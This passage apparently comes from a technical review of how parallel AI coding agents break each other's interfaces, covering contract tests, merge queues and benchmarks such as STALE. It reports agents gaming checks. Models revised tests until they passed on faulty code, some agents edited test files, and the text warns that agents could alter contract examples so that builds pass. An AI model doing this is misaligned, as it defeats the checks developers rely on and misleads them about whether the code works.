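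There is little evidence that contract testing is worth the effort. Schwarz and colleagues searched the academic literature and found only 11 relevant papers, published between 2018 and 2022. One of them, *An Empirical Analysis of Microservices Systems Using Consumer-Driven Contract Testing* (Ayas, Fischer and colleagues, 2022), examined 16 code repositories and studied four that used the method. It describes how those projects organise their tests, but not whether they have fewer failures. The experiment with planted defects shows what contract tests can detect, but it covers one project, which the lead author helped to run, and has no comparison group. It is still unknown whether teams that adopt the method break each other's software less often.

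### When AI agents write the contracts

AI agents could take over much of the work that discouraged those teams. Pact already offers tools that let an AI assistant generate and review contract tests. But an agent that has misunderstood an interface could write the same misunderstanding into the contract.

There is good evidence of this problem in ordinary tests. Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026), in *On the risk of coding before testing*, had five language models solve programming tasks. From the incorrect solutions to each task, they excluded the most obvious failures and chose the one that was hardest to detect. Tests that a model wrote before any code detected about 25% of the faults, while tests written after the faulty code detected about 14%. Asking the model to reason step by step made no apparent difference. Most of the models were small, such as GPT-5-mini and Claude Haiku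 4.5, so stronger models may do better with both kinds of test.

For *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing*, Charoosaei, Richter and Papadakis (2026) planted faults in 145 past changes to three large Python projects and had an LLM write tests for the faulty code without showing it the correct version. Depending on the project, 8–17% of the tests passed on the faulty code and failed on the correct code. Only 2.4–4.8% did the opposite and revealed the fault.

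The model revised each test for up to six rounds, trying to make it pass on the code it had been given. Existing tools work similarly and discard tests that still fail, so they would have discarded every test that revealed a fault. Of the tests that passed only on the faulty code, 83–91% still did so after several later changes to the projects. A developer who eventually fixes such a fault will see a test fail and may conclude that the repair is wrong.

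*Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate* (2026) has an example in which a function compares two pieces of text incorrectly, and the model writes a test that requires the incorrect answer.

These experiments did not involve contracts between components, where the effect should depend on which agent writes which part. Suppose the Billing agent wrongly treats `total` as cents. It writes code that divides by 100, and a contract in which a 40-euro order has a `total` of 4000. Billing's own test passes because the code and the contract contain the same mistake. But the real Orders returns 40, so the replay fails if the contract requires the exact value. The contract then catches the error because a different agent wrote Orders.

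If one agent writes Orders, Billing and the contract, it may make the same mistake in all three. Suppose the shop wants `total` to include tax, and the agent leaves tax out everywhere. Contract tests check only whether components agree with each other, so the replay passes and customers get the wrong invoices.

An agent might also write Billing's contract by calling Orders and copying the response. This is quick, and the contract will pass the first time, but any bug in that response becomes a requirement, much as in the tests that Charoosaei and colleagues studied. The contract may also include fields that Billing never reads, which causes the `InStock` problem again.

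It therefore seems better for an agent to write the contract from the requirements before it sees any code, and for a different agent to write the provider. But in Konstantinou and colleagues' experiment, even the tests written first missed three-quarters of the faults. *How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs* (2026) found that models' tests found more faults when the expected results came from a written specification, but that people still had to check those results.

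Contracts make that check fairly easy, because a person can read an example without reading the code. The shop's owner can confirm that an order of 40 euros should have a `total` of 40. Somebody also has to make sure that agents don't change the example later just to make a failed build pass. When Billing and Orders have separate repositories, the Orders agent can't edit Billing's contract, although it can still edit the code that creates the order. In a shared repository, an agent can edit both unless its harness prevents it.

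## How drift is detected and what each check misses

A contract covers only what somebody thought to write down, so most teams also use other checks, some before merging a patch and some after the new code is in use. Each check compares different things and needs different information, so drift can pass several of them before one detects it.

### Checks that do not run the program

The first check is usually the textual merge, in which Git compares the two edited versions of the files with their most recent common ancestor. In *Asymmetric Repository Lineage Modeling and Verifier-Guided Coordination in Concurrent AI Coding Agents*, Subramanian, Xu and Karthik (2026) merged pairs of pull requests (patches submitted for merging) from AI agents. The median merge took 0.02 seconds. Of 5,936 pairs that had edited some of the same source files, 21% had a textual conflict.

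Comparing only the lists of edited files misses many conflicts. In another sample of 715 pairs of pull requests, 167 conflicted, and in 79 of those the two pull requests had no edited file in common. Each list covers only what changed since that pull request began, but the merge goes back to the common ancestor, so it also includes older changes that one branch has and the other lacks. Subramanian and colleagues recommend merging every pair instead.

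A compiler or type checker compares each use of a function or value with its declaration. It needs the code of both components and a language that declares types. If the Billing component calls a function in the Orders component with the old arguments, and the two compile together, the agent gets an error within minutes. If Billing instead requests a record from Orders over a network, its compiler has no access to the Orders code and can at most check Billing against a copy of the schema, which may be out of date.

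Interface comparison tools compare two versions of a provider's interface and need no consumer code. The tool oasdiff compares OpenAPI descriptions of web APIs, buf compares Protocol Buffers schemas, and japicmp compares compiled releases of a Java library. Each applies a list of compatibility rules. If the Orders agent renames `total` to `amount`, oasdiff reports a removed field. Depending on its settings, buf can accept the rename because the field number is the same, or reject it because consumers' source code would no longer compile.

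A tool that compares interface descriptions misses changes that the descriptions don't record. If the Orders agent writes the OpenAPI file by hand and doesn't update it when the code changes, oasdiff finds no difference. Japicmp avoids this problem by reading the compiled code. None of the three tools checks which parts of an interface each consumer uses, so they also report the removal of a field that nobody reads.

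### Tests written for one merge

Researchers call it a semantic conflict when two patches merge cleanly but one upsets the behaviour of the other. The project's existing tests may not cover the affected behaviour, so some tools write new tests for each merge. One of them is SAM, the tool for Java programs presented in *Detecting Semantic Conflicts with Unit Tests*. It works like this:

1. After a clean merge, SAM collects four versions of the program: the common ancestor, each developer's version and the merged version.
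2. It looks for a method, constructor or field that both developers changed, and stops if there is none.
3. Test generators produce tests that capture how the developers' versions behave.
4. SAM runs every test on all four versions.
5. It reports a conflict if the results fit certain patterns. For example, a test may pass on the first three versions and fail on the merged one, as in the Jsoup case where both developers deleted a call. Or a test may fail on the ancestor, pass on one developer's version and fail after the merge, which means that the developer's improvement has been lost.

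SAM found nine of 28 known conflicts and raised few false alarms when it used its best combination of generators. It can't determine whether a difference is a mistake, because that depends on what the developers intended.

The second step saves a lot of work but misses a lot of drift. In the price service from Xia and colleagues, one patch changed `get_price` and `update_price`, while the other added `bulk_update`. The patches share no function, so a tool with SAM's rule would generate no tests.

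Language models have so far added a little to conflict detection. Barbosa, Borba and Da Silva (2025), in *Detecção de Conflitos Semânticos com Testes Gerados por LLM*, used Code Llama 70B to write tests for 79 merges, 29 of which had conflicts. The tests from eight configurations combined found five conflicts, one of them new, and raised no false alarms. In the new conflict, both developers had added entries to the same list, and a test that expected the 23 entries of one version failed on the other. Generating the tests took 132 hours, and at most 12% of them compiled. The best conventional generator had found six conflicts in about two hours.

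*Assessing the Effectiveness of Large Language Models in Detecting Semantic Conflicts* (2026), by the same researchers, tested Llama, Gemma, DeepSeek and Qwen models that they could run locally. No single model beat the conventional generators, but several models together did, finding three conflicts that SAM had missed. A current coding agent, which can run its tests and repair those that don't compile, would probably do better, but it would still have to guess which behaviour to test.

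Static analysis traces which values each patch can affect, without running the program or needing tests. Its usual weakness is false alarms. Lira and Santos (2025), in *The Effect of Pointer Analysis on Semantic Conflict Detection*, added a step that works out which names can refer to the same object. This greatly reduced false alarms but missed so many more conflicts that they recommend combining the two approaches. *RefFilter* instead is designed to recognise refactorings, edits that reorganise code without changing what it does.

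### Merging unfinished work in the background

In the three projects Brun and colleagues studied, 133 of the 1,428 clean merges (9%) failed. Of these, 24 failed to build and 109 failed their tests. The failure rate was 5% in Git, 16% in the database Voldemort and 34% in the programming language Perl. The paper gives a figure of 33% for clean merges, but that is the share of conflicts that were not textual.

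These figures may be somewhat high. Brun and colleagues assumed that developers commit code only when all its tests pass. If some committed code that was already failing, the count includes failures the merge did not cause. Xia and colleagues avoid this by also testing each patch alone.

Many of the conflicts had existed for days before anyone merged. Brun and colleagues therefore built Crystal, which merges copies of each developer's committed but unshared work in the background, builds the result and runs the tests. In their example, George edits a library that Ringo also uses. Crystal warns George that his changes and Ringo's would together fail a test, while both developers still remember what they changed. Other tools produce many false alarms because they warn people whenever they edit related files, whereas Crystal reports only merges that failed when it tried them.

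Crystal needs read access to everyone's repository and a good set of tests. The accounting firm would be unlikely to give the shop access to its unfinished code. Six of the nine projects in the study had no substantial test suite that the researchers could run, so Crystal could not have reported failed tests there. It also needs people who want the warnings. One developer who tried it lost interest because conflicts seemed rare, and later spent time fixing a bug that a colleague had fixed six days earlier.

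### Merge queues

Most teams wait until a change is finished and test it just before merging. Testing it on its own branch isn't enough, because other changes may have entered main, the shared version of the code, since the branch began. A merge queue solves this by ordering approved changes and testing each one together with main and every change ahead of it. A change enters main if it passes. If it fails, GitHub's merge queue removes it and notifies its author (GitHub, 2023).

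*State of Merge Queues 2026* (Danjou, 2026) covers 153,000 merges by about 160 teams that use the merge queue sold by Danjou's company, Mergify. The table shows how often changes that had passed their own tests were in a group that failed in the queue.

| Developers on the team | Share of merges in a failed group |
|---|---|
| 2–5 | 0.8% |
| 6–15 | 1.0% |
| 16–40 | 2.5% |
| More than 40 | 12.5% |

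Danjou presents these as the rates at which changes would have broken main, but they are probably too high, because a failed group also includes changes that broke nothing. On private code the rate was 5.1%, and the average failed group had about six changes. If only one of the six caused the failure, the true rate is closer to 1%. The rise with team size is still plausible, because larger teams have more changes in progress at once, but part of it may come from larger groups.

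The same problem affects Danjou's finding that changes with signs of AI assistance were in failed groups less often than other changes (1.9% against 4.4%). The gap remained within the same repositories and among changes of similar size, but teams that leave visible signs of AI assistance may differ in other ways.

### The cost of testing combinations

With n changes there are n(n−1)/2 pairs, so 10 changes make 45 pairs and 100 make 4,950. Testing every pair can still miss a failure because, as Xia and colleagues point out, some failures may need three or more changes together. Suppose Billing's invoice has room for two more lines, and three agents each add one. Any one or two of the new lines fit, but all three run off the page. Ten changes make 120 groups of three and 1,023 groups of any size.

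A queue avoids most of this testing because it tests only combinations that are about to be merged. Ten changes need ten test runs if nothing fails, and the third invoice line fails because the queue tests it on top of the other two. But if each run takes half an hour, the last author waits five hours. Queues use two main methods to shorten the wait.

A merge queue can batch changes, testing several in one run and merging them all if the run passes. If the run fails, the queue splits the batch to find the change that broke it. Batching works well when failures are rare. If each change has a 2% chance of failing, a batch of eight passes 85% of the time. At 20%, it passes only 17% of the time, and most of the queue's work is splitting failed batches. In Danjou's data, 94% of merges on private code went through without batching.

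Speculation means testing a change before the results for those ahead of it are known. The queues of GitHub and GitLab, a similar service, test each change as if every earlier one will pass. When one fails, they have to test all the later ones again. *CI at Scale* (Juloori, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes a more elaborate queue at the transport company Uber, where over 4,000 engineers submit tens of thousands of changes a month. It considers every possible outcome, which means seven possible builds for three changes that might affect each other. The last column assumes that each change has a 90% chance of passing.

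| Change to test | Earlier changes included | Chance that the queue needs the result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | 100% |
| 2 | 1 | 90% |
| 2 | None | 10% |
| 3 | 1 and 2 | 81% |
| 3 | 1 only | 9% |
| 3 | 2 only | 9% |
| 3 | None | 1% |

Running the three most likely builds at once is enough in 81% of cases. The number of possible builds roughly doubles with each change, so Uber's queue runs only those above a certain likelihood. It also estimates how long each build will take, and lets a small change overtake a large one if the small change gets the same result with and without the large one. Before these last improvements, the queue abandoned an estimated 40–65% of builds in Uber's main repositories because newer ones looked more promising. The improvements reduced its use of testing resources by about 53%.

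Uber's queue saves more time by testing changes separately when they affect unrelated parts of the code. This requires knowing which parts are related. A list of each component's build dependencies typically won't show that Billing reads a record from Orders over a network, so a queue that relied on that list could miss the switch to cents.

### When agents submit more changes than a queue can test

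The maintainers of Effect, an open-source library, asked a contributor not to send a hundred pull requests a day. According to Effect's *Astra vs. The Boys*, the contributor then set an agent a target of 99. The project received 207 pull requests in three days and used up its quota of test machines. Those 207 changes form 21,321 pairs. Merging every pair takes about seven minutes at 0.02 seconds each, but running a ten-minute test suite on every pair would take 148 days of computer time. A simple queue that tests the changes one at a time would need about 35 hours if nothing failed.

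Mike Krieger, then chief product officer of Anthropic, said that the company's merge queue became a bottleneck when many more pull requests came in, and that Anthropic had to "completely re-architect it". Trunk, which sells a merge queue, quotes him.

More computers help only up to a point, after which somebody has to choose what to test. *Improving Merge Pipeline Throughput in Continuous Integration via Pull Request Prioritization* (2025) proposes delaying changes that will probably fail until after busy hours. This helps when everything can be tested by the evening. In a simulated queue from *Worse Together* (2026), four agents each have a pull request to merge before a release in 105 minutes. Testing all four takes 130 minutes, so the best plan drops one. If the agents work for different principals, one principal has to accept that its agent's change will miss the release.

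AI agents could manage the queue themselves, but so far they do it badly. *BulkPR-Bench* (Xiong, Yu and colleagues, 2026) contains 581 changes written for 18 real projects, about 32 per project, with some designed to interact. Some pairs conflict, some conflicts appear only when three changes are combined, and some changes work only together. An agent had to merge as many changes as it safely could. The public tests exposed only some of the interactions, and hidden checks revealed the rest.

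A plain merge queue never delivered a whole set of queued changes safely, because it relied on the public tests. It also rejects changes that work only as a group. If one agent renames `total` in Orders and another updates Billing to match, each change fails without the other, so the queue rejects both unless somebody combines them.

At their best, six language models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.4, did better than the queue. They found the complete, correct solution in 8 of 324 runs and merged something unsafe in 226. When Xiong and colleagues told the models which changes interacted, the models' scores on those changes rose by 22 to 50 percentage points, so much of the difficulty seems to lie in finding the dependencies. The researchers put many interactions in these queues, so the results don't show how often an ordinary queue goes wrong. Newer models may also do better.

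### Copied traffic and monitoring

Once a change is in main, the shop can try it on real requests before any customer depends on it. It runs the old and new versions of Orders side by side, sends both a copy of each request and compares their responses, but returns only the old version's responses to consumers. For example, when Billing requests order 17, the old version returns a `total` of 40 and the new one returns 4000, so the comparison shows the difference immediately, even though nobody wrote a test for it.

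Some differences are harmless, such as the time printed on each response. Diffy, a tool that Twitter released in 2015, runs two copies of the old version and treats any difference between them as noise. Requests that change data need more care, because a copied payment could charge the customer twice. The method also covers only the requests that arrive during the comparison, so a comparison in June won't include Billing's January report.

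The last check is monitoring, which compares the running system with its own past behaviour or with set limits. Many teams first send a small share of requests to the new version, so that a failure harms few customers. Errors are easy to count, so a missing field usually shows up quickly. The switch to cents causes no errors, so monitoring would detect it only if somebody had set an alert on, say, the average invoice size. Someone also has to act on the alert, as Knight Capital's unread e-mails showed.

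### Which checks find which kinds of drift

In this table, "yes" means the check normally reports the drift if it has the information it needs and covers the part of the interface that changed.

| Check | Name | Arguments | Type | Shape | Meaning | Invariant | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Textual merge | No | No | No | No | No | No | No |
| Compiler or type checker | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Sometimes | No | No |
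| Interface comparison | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Rarely | No | No |
| Contract tests | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Sometimes | Rarely | Rarely |
| Tests on the combined code | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Sometimes | Sometimes | Rarely |
| Copied traffic | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Sometimes | Sometimes |
| Monitoring | Yes | Yes | Sometimes | Sometimes | Sometimes | Rarely | Sometimes |

A textual merge can stop drift when both agents happen to edit the same lines, but it doesn't check for drift. A compiler can catch a change of unit if the code has separate types for euros and cents that can't be added together. That protection ends when Orders sends the amount to another program as a plain number. Few schemas record units, so an interface comparison rarely catches such a change.

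Contract tests catch the switch to cents if the contract gives an exact value. They can also catch a `total` that doesn't match the item prices, because a single response shows the mismatch. But Pact runs each interaction separately, so it would miss the out-of-date price in the cache. A test on the combined code can run the whole sequence, but only if the test's author thinks to include it.

Comparing copied traffic is a good way to detect changes in meaning because it checks actual values. It would probably miss the cache failure, though, because nobody calls `bulk_update` yet and there are no real requests to copy. Timing failures come and go between runs, so a traffic comparison may treat them as noise.

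Monitoring only sometimes detects mismatched types and shapes because some mismatches don't cause errors. In the coffee-shop plugin, a change in what a library returned led to an empty list, and the program kept running without an error.

### Whether combined testing makes contracts unnecessary

The best argument for relying on combined tests is that they can catch dependencies nobody foresaw. The agent that wrote `bulk_update` could not have asked for a contract about a cache it didn't know existed, but a test on the merged code can expose the out-of-date price even if the test's author doesn't know about the cache. Combined tests also reveal accidental dependencies, such as Billing's reliance on the order of a list, and save consumer teams the work of writing contracts.

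That argument works best when all the code is in one repository and the tests are thorough, but both conditions often fail. In *BulkPR-Bench*, the public tests could not detect between 12% and 42% of the interactions in each project, and a queue that relied on those tests merged them. Danjou writes that a merge queue "keeps main buildable" but does not "keep main good". The shop and the accounting firm can run a combined test before release only if one of them shares its code or a working copy of its service.

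Combined tests also run only after both agents have finished, and a failed test may not show which component should change. A contract can settle this in advance, and Billing's agent can build to it before the new version of Orders exists.

A merge queue also misses incompatibilities between old and new versions. It tests the newest Orders with the newest Billing, but the shop rarely replaces both at the same moment. If one patch renames `total` on both sides, every combined test passes, but Billing can still fail during the hour when the new Orders is running with the old Billing. Pact's table of compatible versions and the rules for schema evolution are meant to prevent this.

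So combined testing can replace many contracts between components that one team builds, tests and releases together, but not those between components with different owners or release dates, where an agent is least likely to learn about a change without a contract. Even in a single repository, a few contracts about what values mean, such as their units, seem worth the effort, because a test can only compare the invoice with an amount that somebody has decided is right.

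## How often coding agents working in parallel break interfaces

Nobody has measured how often AI coding agents working in parallel break each other's interfaces in everyday use. Researchers have staged such breaks in experiments, recorded them while one agent directed several others, and looked for traces of them in public code. Their figures range from almost never to almost always, mainly because the studies chose their tasks differently.

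### What STALE counts

Xia and colleagues built STALE, a benchmark for failures that occur only when two patches are combined. Both patches start from the same commit, and an agent writing one can't see the other. The researchers test each patch alone, then merge the two and test the result. They reuse the original patches because rewritten ones might contain different mistakes.

The measure, Δ, is the number of tests that fail with patches A and B together but do not fail with either patch alone.

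Suppose the shop keeps Orders and Billing in one repository. Tests 1–5 cover the Orders agent's task, and tests 6–10 cover the Billing agent's task.

| Code under test | Failures when all ten tests run every time | Failures when each patch runs only its own task's tests |
|---|---|---|
| Orders patch alone | 7 | None |
| Billing patch alone | 3 | None |
| Both patches | 3, 7, 9 | 3, 7, 9 |
| Δ | 1 (test 9) | 3 (tests 3, 7 and 9) |

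The middle column gives the correct count. Tests 3 and 7 already fail with only one patch applied, so combining the patches didn't cause those failures. Xia and colleagues at first graded as in the last column, running one task's tests on each patch but both tasks' tests on the merged code, which produced false interference. Some agents had also edited the test files, which could prevent the hidden tests from running consistently. After the researchers fixed both problems, nearly all the apparent interference between reviewed changes disappeared.

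The corrected procedure may miss some real interference. Suppose test 7 checks a discount line that the Billing patch adds to invoices. With the Orders patch alone there is no discount line, so test 7 fails even though the Orders patch has broken nothing. If test 7 also fails on the merged code because Orders has renamed a field that the discount line needs, the formula leaves out a real failure. The benchmark's hidden tests fail until somebody makes the change they check, so the formula, taken literally, would exclude most tests of new features. Those are the tests most likely to fail when new code calls a renamed function.

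### One failure in 834 runs, or 105 in 108

The researchers used STALE in three settings. In the synthetic one, they added four small helper functions to Django and asked an agent to write code that called them. Meanwhile, a script changed one to four of the helpers by renaming them, adding a required argument or changing what they returned. For renames and added arguments, every run had as many failures as changed helpers. The same result occurred when GPT-5.5 was tested with newly invented names, so memorized Django code probably doesn't explain the failures.

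This result was expected, because code that calls a function by a name that no longer exists has to fail. The synthetic tasks mostly confirm that the measure works, but they also show that giving agents information about a change can prevent failures. Agents that saw the finished change before they started had no failures from renames or added arguments, and averaged 0.13 failures per run when the return type had changed.

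The second setting used 685 merged Django pull requests. The researchers formed 4,262 pairs that had edited at least one source file in common, and 417 pairs passed their checks. A model they describe as "GPT-5-class" then solved each task in these pairs again without seeing the other task. One of the 834 runs showed interference, in a single test. GPT-5.5 showed no interference in 72 runs on the pairs with the strongest links.

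In the third setting, the researchers applied the three kinds of scripted change to real code, using 12 existing Django helpers, including `phone2numeric`. GPT-5.5 wrote new code that used the helper, three times for each combination of helper and change, for a total of 108 runs. In 105 of them (97%), the agent's code passed its tests in isolation, merged cleanly and then failed.

The researchers repeated the 108 runs after sending the agent a short, accurate description of the finished change, and 89 (82%) succeeded, including all 36 runs with a changed return type. When the change was a new required argument, the agent sometimes edited the helper itself, which caused a textual conflict. Of the patches that merged cleanly, 93% worked. This implies that about 12 of the 19 failures were textual conflicts and about seven were silent failures, in which the patch merged cleanly but did not work.

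### Why STALE does not give an everyday rate

How often two patches interfere depends on how often one changes something the other newly relies on, and on how often that dependency then causes a failure. The constructed tasks measure only the second rate, because every pair contains a dependency by design. At a 97% failure rate, the share of pairs that fail would be nearly the same as the share that have such a dependency, and nobody knows whether that share is closer to one in a hundred or one in a thousand.

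The scripted changes are also more disruptive than many real ones. Xia and colleagues linked each helper to a pair of real pull requests with a similar dependency. In one pair, the first pull request changed the arguments of the function `as_sql`, and the second added code that called it. The two worked together because the first had only added to the interface. A developer renaming a helper can likewise keep the old name working for a while, as in expand and contract, but the scripted changes never kept the old name.

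The figure of one in 834 is probably too low for everyday work. Developers had already reviewed and merged these pull requests, so someone may have fixed any mismatch before the final version, or written the later change knowing about the earlier one. The researchers also dropped pairs with textual conflicts, about 36% of the candidates in a sample batch, and kept only pairs that shared a source file, although much drift occurs between components in different files. The formula may also exclude tests of new features.

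The newest model in the benchmark is GPT-5.5, and Xia and colleagues submitted the paper in June 2026. A stronger model should do no better on the blind renames, because it still isn't given the new name. It might make better use of the message. It might also look for signs of other ongoing work, but the experiment gives an agent no way to find any.

### When one agent directs the others

The agents in STALE have no coordinator. Several coding tools now let a main agent split up its task and start sub-agents, so at least one agent has an overview of the work. *When Sub-Agents Work in Parallel* (Li and colleagues, October 2026) compares three such tools with sub-agents switched on and off. Each tool attempted the same 354 tasks both ways, for a total of 2,124 runs costing more than $20,000. The counts below are calculated from the success rates for each group of tasks.

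| Tool and model | Tasks solved without sub-agents | Tasks solved with sub-agents | Text processed with sub-agents, relative to without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex with GPT-5.4 | 146 (41%) | 154 (44%) | 3.3 times |
| Claude Code with Claude Opus 5 | 164 (46%) | 122 (34%) | 1.4 times |
| Kimi Code with Kimi K3 | 155 (44%) | 136 (38%) | 2.4 times |

The declines for Claude Code and Kimi Code are statistically significant, while the small gain for Codex could be due to chance. Sub-agents did the most harm on short tasks. Claude Code's successes fell from 83 to 59 on 100 single-bug repairs, but rose from two to six on the 28 longest tasks. Working in parallel also increased average running time in 14 of the 15 combinations of tool and task group.

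To find out what went wrong, reviewers read all 1,062 runs with sub-agents switched on, next to the matching runs without them. Two reviewers labelled each run independently and then settled their disagreements. They found coordination failures in 650 runs and gave 804 labels in total. These are some of them:

| Failure | Labels |
|---|---|
| Agents wrote to the same or related files without coordinating | 213 |
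| The main agent used up its budget on too many sub-agents | 154 |
| Sub-agents stopped before finishing their work | 128 |
| A sub-agent did not receive all its requirements | 23 |
| Agents built related components without an agreed interface | 5 |

The mismatched Python library described earlier, which failed nine tests, is one of the five. At first sight, missing contracts are a very small problem for these tools, much smaller than agents overwriting each other's files.

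### Whether the main agent prevents interface failures

A main agent can settle the shared interface before it hands out any work. When Kimi Code rebuilt seqtk, a program for processing genetic sequences, the main agent first wrote the code that reads sequences and passes each command to the right component. It then divided 22 commands among 20 sub-agents and gave each the shared interface and its own files. The run still failed most of its tests. The main agent allowed the sub-agents two hours although the whole task was limited to 40 minutes, and time ran out before it could combine their work.

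The timing of the other runs fits this explanation for Claude Code and Kimi Code, which started their first sub-agent 22% and 26% of the way through the median run with sub-agents. Codex started its first after only 4%, often before it had planned the rest of the task. If early planning were the main protection, Codex should have had many missing contracts, but the whole study found only five.

Codex may have avoided them in a different way. It seldom ran more than three sub-agents at once, and in about a quarter of its runs it created sub-agents but never ran two at the same time. Its main agent also kept part of the code for itself. But 63% of the labels for Codex concerned concurrent writes, so a late plan may have led to file conflicts instead.

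The tasks probably helped all three tools. Most of them ask an agent to rebuild or translate existing software, and one set comes with a written specification that lists the functions and their arguments. Sub-agents that follow the same specification already share much of an interface contract. A new product has no such document until somebody writes one. Separating these explanations would require running the same tasks with and without shared code in place at the start, which Li and colleagues didn't do.

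One reason to treat five as a minimum is that some concurrent writes are also interface failures. In one run, Codex's main agent had built a program and its supporting modules, and a sub-agent then replaced the main file with one that expected different modules. The reviewers classified this as a concurrent write. Khatua and colleagues describe a similar case between two agents of equal standing, in which a merge without conflicts lost a function that one agent had added and the program failed on import.

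Many runs also ended before the agents had combined their code, so no mismatch could appear. On 50 tasks that required rebuilding whole programs, Claude Code and Kimi Code with sub-agents passed fewer than 2% of the tests. No label covers an agent that received a clear contract and ignored it. The reviewers worked from the agents' records and the test results, so they could easily miss drift that left no trace in either.

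### Longer runs and newer models

*When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding?* (Lyu, Yin and Zhang, 2026) repeated this kind of comparison in November with newer models. On 30 randomly chosen programs, sub-agents raised the average share of hidden tests passed from 76.2% to 77.4% with GPT-5.6 Sol, from 69.5% to 71.0% with GPT-6 Sol, and from 79.5% to 84.2% with GPT-6.1 Sol. Runs with sub-agents cost about three times as much. With Claude Opus 5.5, on ten of the programs, the share rose from 90.7% to 95.5% at a similar extra cost.

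These results are better than those for Claude Code and Kimi Code in the October study, but they provide little evidence about interfaces. In 29 of the 30 runs with GPT-5.6 Sol, the main agent wrote all the code while the sub-agents only investigated and checked, so there were no components written by different agents that could be incompatible.

For a few hard programs, Lyu and colleagues let the agents work for hours and told the main agent to give each sub-agent its own module. Interface failures did appear in these runs. In one run with GPT-6.1 Sol, a sub-agent called another's module with an argument that the module didn't accept. This made 34 tests fail, and a third sub-agent fixed the mismatch 80 minutes later.

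In another run, GPT-5.6 Sol rebuilt the programming language Lua. The main agent wrote the core and assigned nine libraries to nine sub-agents. Two of the libraries needed the core to keep a readable list of the functions currently running, but no agent was assigned to provide it. A single agent passed 76 tests that the group failed, and 69 of them depended on this list. Each library could be correct by itself, and no sub-agent had violated an agreed interface, because the agents had never agreed on one for the list.

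The researchers use the term "coupling break" for an edit to code that every input passes through, such as a new error check that rejects valid input. Runs with sub-agents had 15 coupling breaks, but only six involved a sub-agent's code. Those six accounted for 20 of the 359 tests that the runs lost permanently, so most of the losses had other causes. Single agents also had 15 coupling breaks, so an agent can evidently break an interface that it wrote itself a few hours earlier.

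The agents' own tests rarely caught these breaks. In a GPT-5.6 Sol run to rebuild a compiler, the main agent added a check that rejected any quoted text followed by a line break, although every import line in the language has that form. It then ran 27 tests, all on one-line programs, and all passed. In 14 of the 15 coupling breaks in runs with sub-agents, the agent tested its edit, but not on any input that the edit had broken.

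Main agents also broke modules they had assigned to sub-agents. Sub-agents wrote code in 70 runs, and in seven of these the main agent edited a sub-agent's module in a way that made at least five passing tests fail. This one-in-ten figure is perhaps the closest these experiments come to a rate of breakage, but it covers only one kind of break, in long runs on programs that the researchers mostly picked for their difficulty.

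Newer models don't clearly reduce how often parallel agents break interfaces. With GPT-5.6 Sol, groups and single agents had temporary breaks at similar rates, 0.32 and 0.27 per hour. With GPT-6.1 Sol, the rate for single agents fell to 0.05 per hour, while the rate for groups was nearly unchanged at 0.33. Part of that gap may be because groups make more edits per hour.

### Evidence from public code

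Studies of real projects don't rely on artificial tasks, but most measure something other than drift. Many use AIDev, a public collection of pull requests that AI agents opened on GitHub. It dates from 2025, so most of the agents it covers are older than those in the experiments above.

Coding agents often work in parallel. Xu, Subramanian and Karthik (2026), in *AI Agent Pull Requests on GitHub*, examined 33,596 pull requests from well-known projects and found that 79.4% were open at the same time as another agent's. They merged a sample of such pairs, one from each project. Textual conflicts occurred in 19.8% of pairs from the same product, such as two from Codex, and in 41.7% of pairs from different products.

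The second figure is only weak evidence that different products work together badly. In October, Subramanian and colleagues compared same-product and mixed pairs within the same 60 projects and found conflicts in 17 and 26 pairs respectively, a difference that could be chance. In *AgenticFlict* (2026), a larger dataset, 27.67% of agents' pull requests conflicted with the branch they were meant to join. None of these studies built the merged code or ran its tests, so they can't show how many clean merges broke an interface.

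*Safer Builders, Risky Maintainers* (Ferdous, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to measuring how often agents working in parallel break interfaces. They compared Python code before and after each change in AIDev and searched for 17 patterns that can break dependent code, such as a removed function or a new parameter. The table gives the share of changed files with at least one of these patterns.

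| Type of work | AI agents | Humans |
|---|---|---|
| New features | 2.89% | 7.74% |
| Bug fixes | 2.69% | 5.32% |
| Performance | 4.12% | 0.90% |
| Refactoring | 6.72% | 4.36% |
| Routine maintenance | 9.35% | 4.95% |
| All | 3.45% | 7.40% |

Overall, agents broke interfaces less often than people did, but they broke them more often when reorganising or maintaining existing code. This may be because agents are good at adding code but worse at working out what depends on existing code, though the study didn't test this. The human pull requests were also larger, changing about 36 of the relevant Python files on average compared with about five for agents, so a few very large human changes could strongly affect the comparison.

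These figures count changes that might break something, so a pull request that renames a function and updates every caller still counts. Like other interface comparisons, the method ignores whether anyone uses a function and misses changes in behaviour. A breaking change becomes a coordination problem when someone else is working on code that depends on the interface at the same time, and the study doesn't show whether that was the case.

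Another approach is to check whether merged code later needs repair. *Who Finishes the Job?* (2026) tracked 6,774 merged pull requests by agents and found that the odds of a later fix were 1.62 times those for human work in the same projects. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026) measured how often developers undid a merged change within 90 days. Codex's rate was about half the human rate and Devin's was about 1.3 times the human rate, while the rates for Copilot, Cursor and Claude Code did not differ from it. Both studies count problems of every kind, so they don't separate interface mismatches from other bugs.

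Companies seldom publish enough detail to show how often coding agents break interfaces. Anthropic's *Issues with Code Execution Tool* (2026) describes one clear interface failure. On 14 February, a code change made two of the company's services incompatible when only one was running the new code. Requests that used the tool returned errors, and the fix came about ten hours after the change. The company said it would add automatic alerts for such incompatibilities. Schema rules are meant to prevent this kind of mismatch between versions. The report doesn't mention whether an AI agent wrote the change.

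A direct measurement would need records of the agents' work from before anyone reviews or repairs it. Xia and colleagues suggest keeping the shared starting commit, each agent's independent patch and the states in between. Companies that run many coding agents could collect these records routinely. A researcher could then merge pairs of unfinished patches and run the tests, much as Crystal did for human developers, and count how often two changes that work separately fail when combined.

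## Coordinating agents by messages, turn-taking or a central planner

An agent can't adapt to a change without information about it. Agents can send each other messages about their work, take turns so that one starts from the other's finished code, or work under a planner that has information about every task. Researchers tried all three methods in 2025 and 2026, and messages helped less than one might expect.

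### Two agents and a message channel

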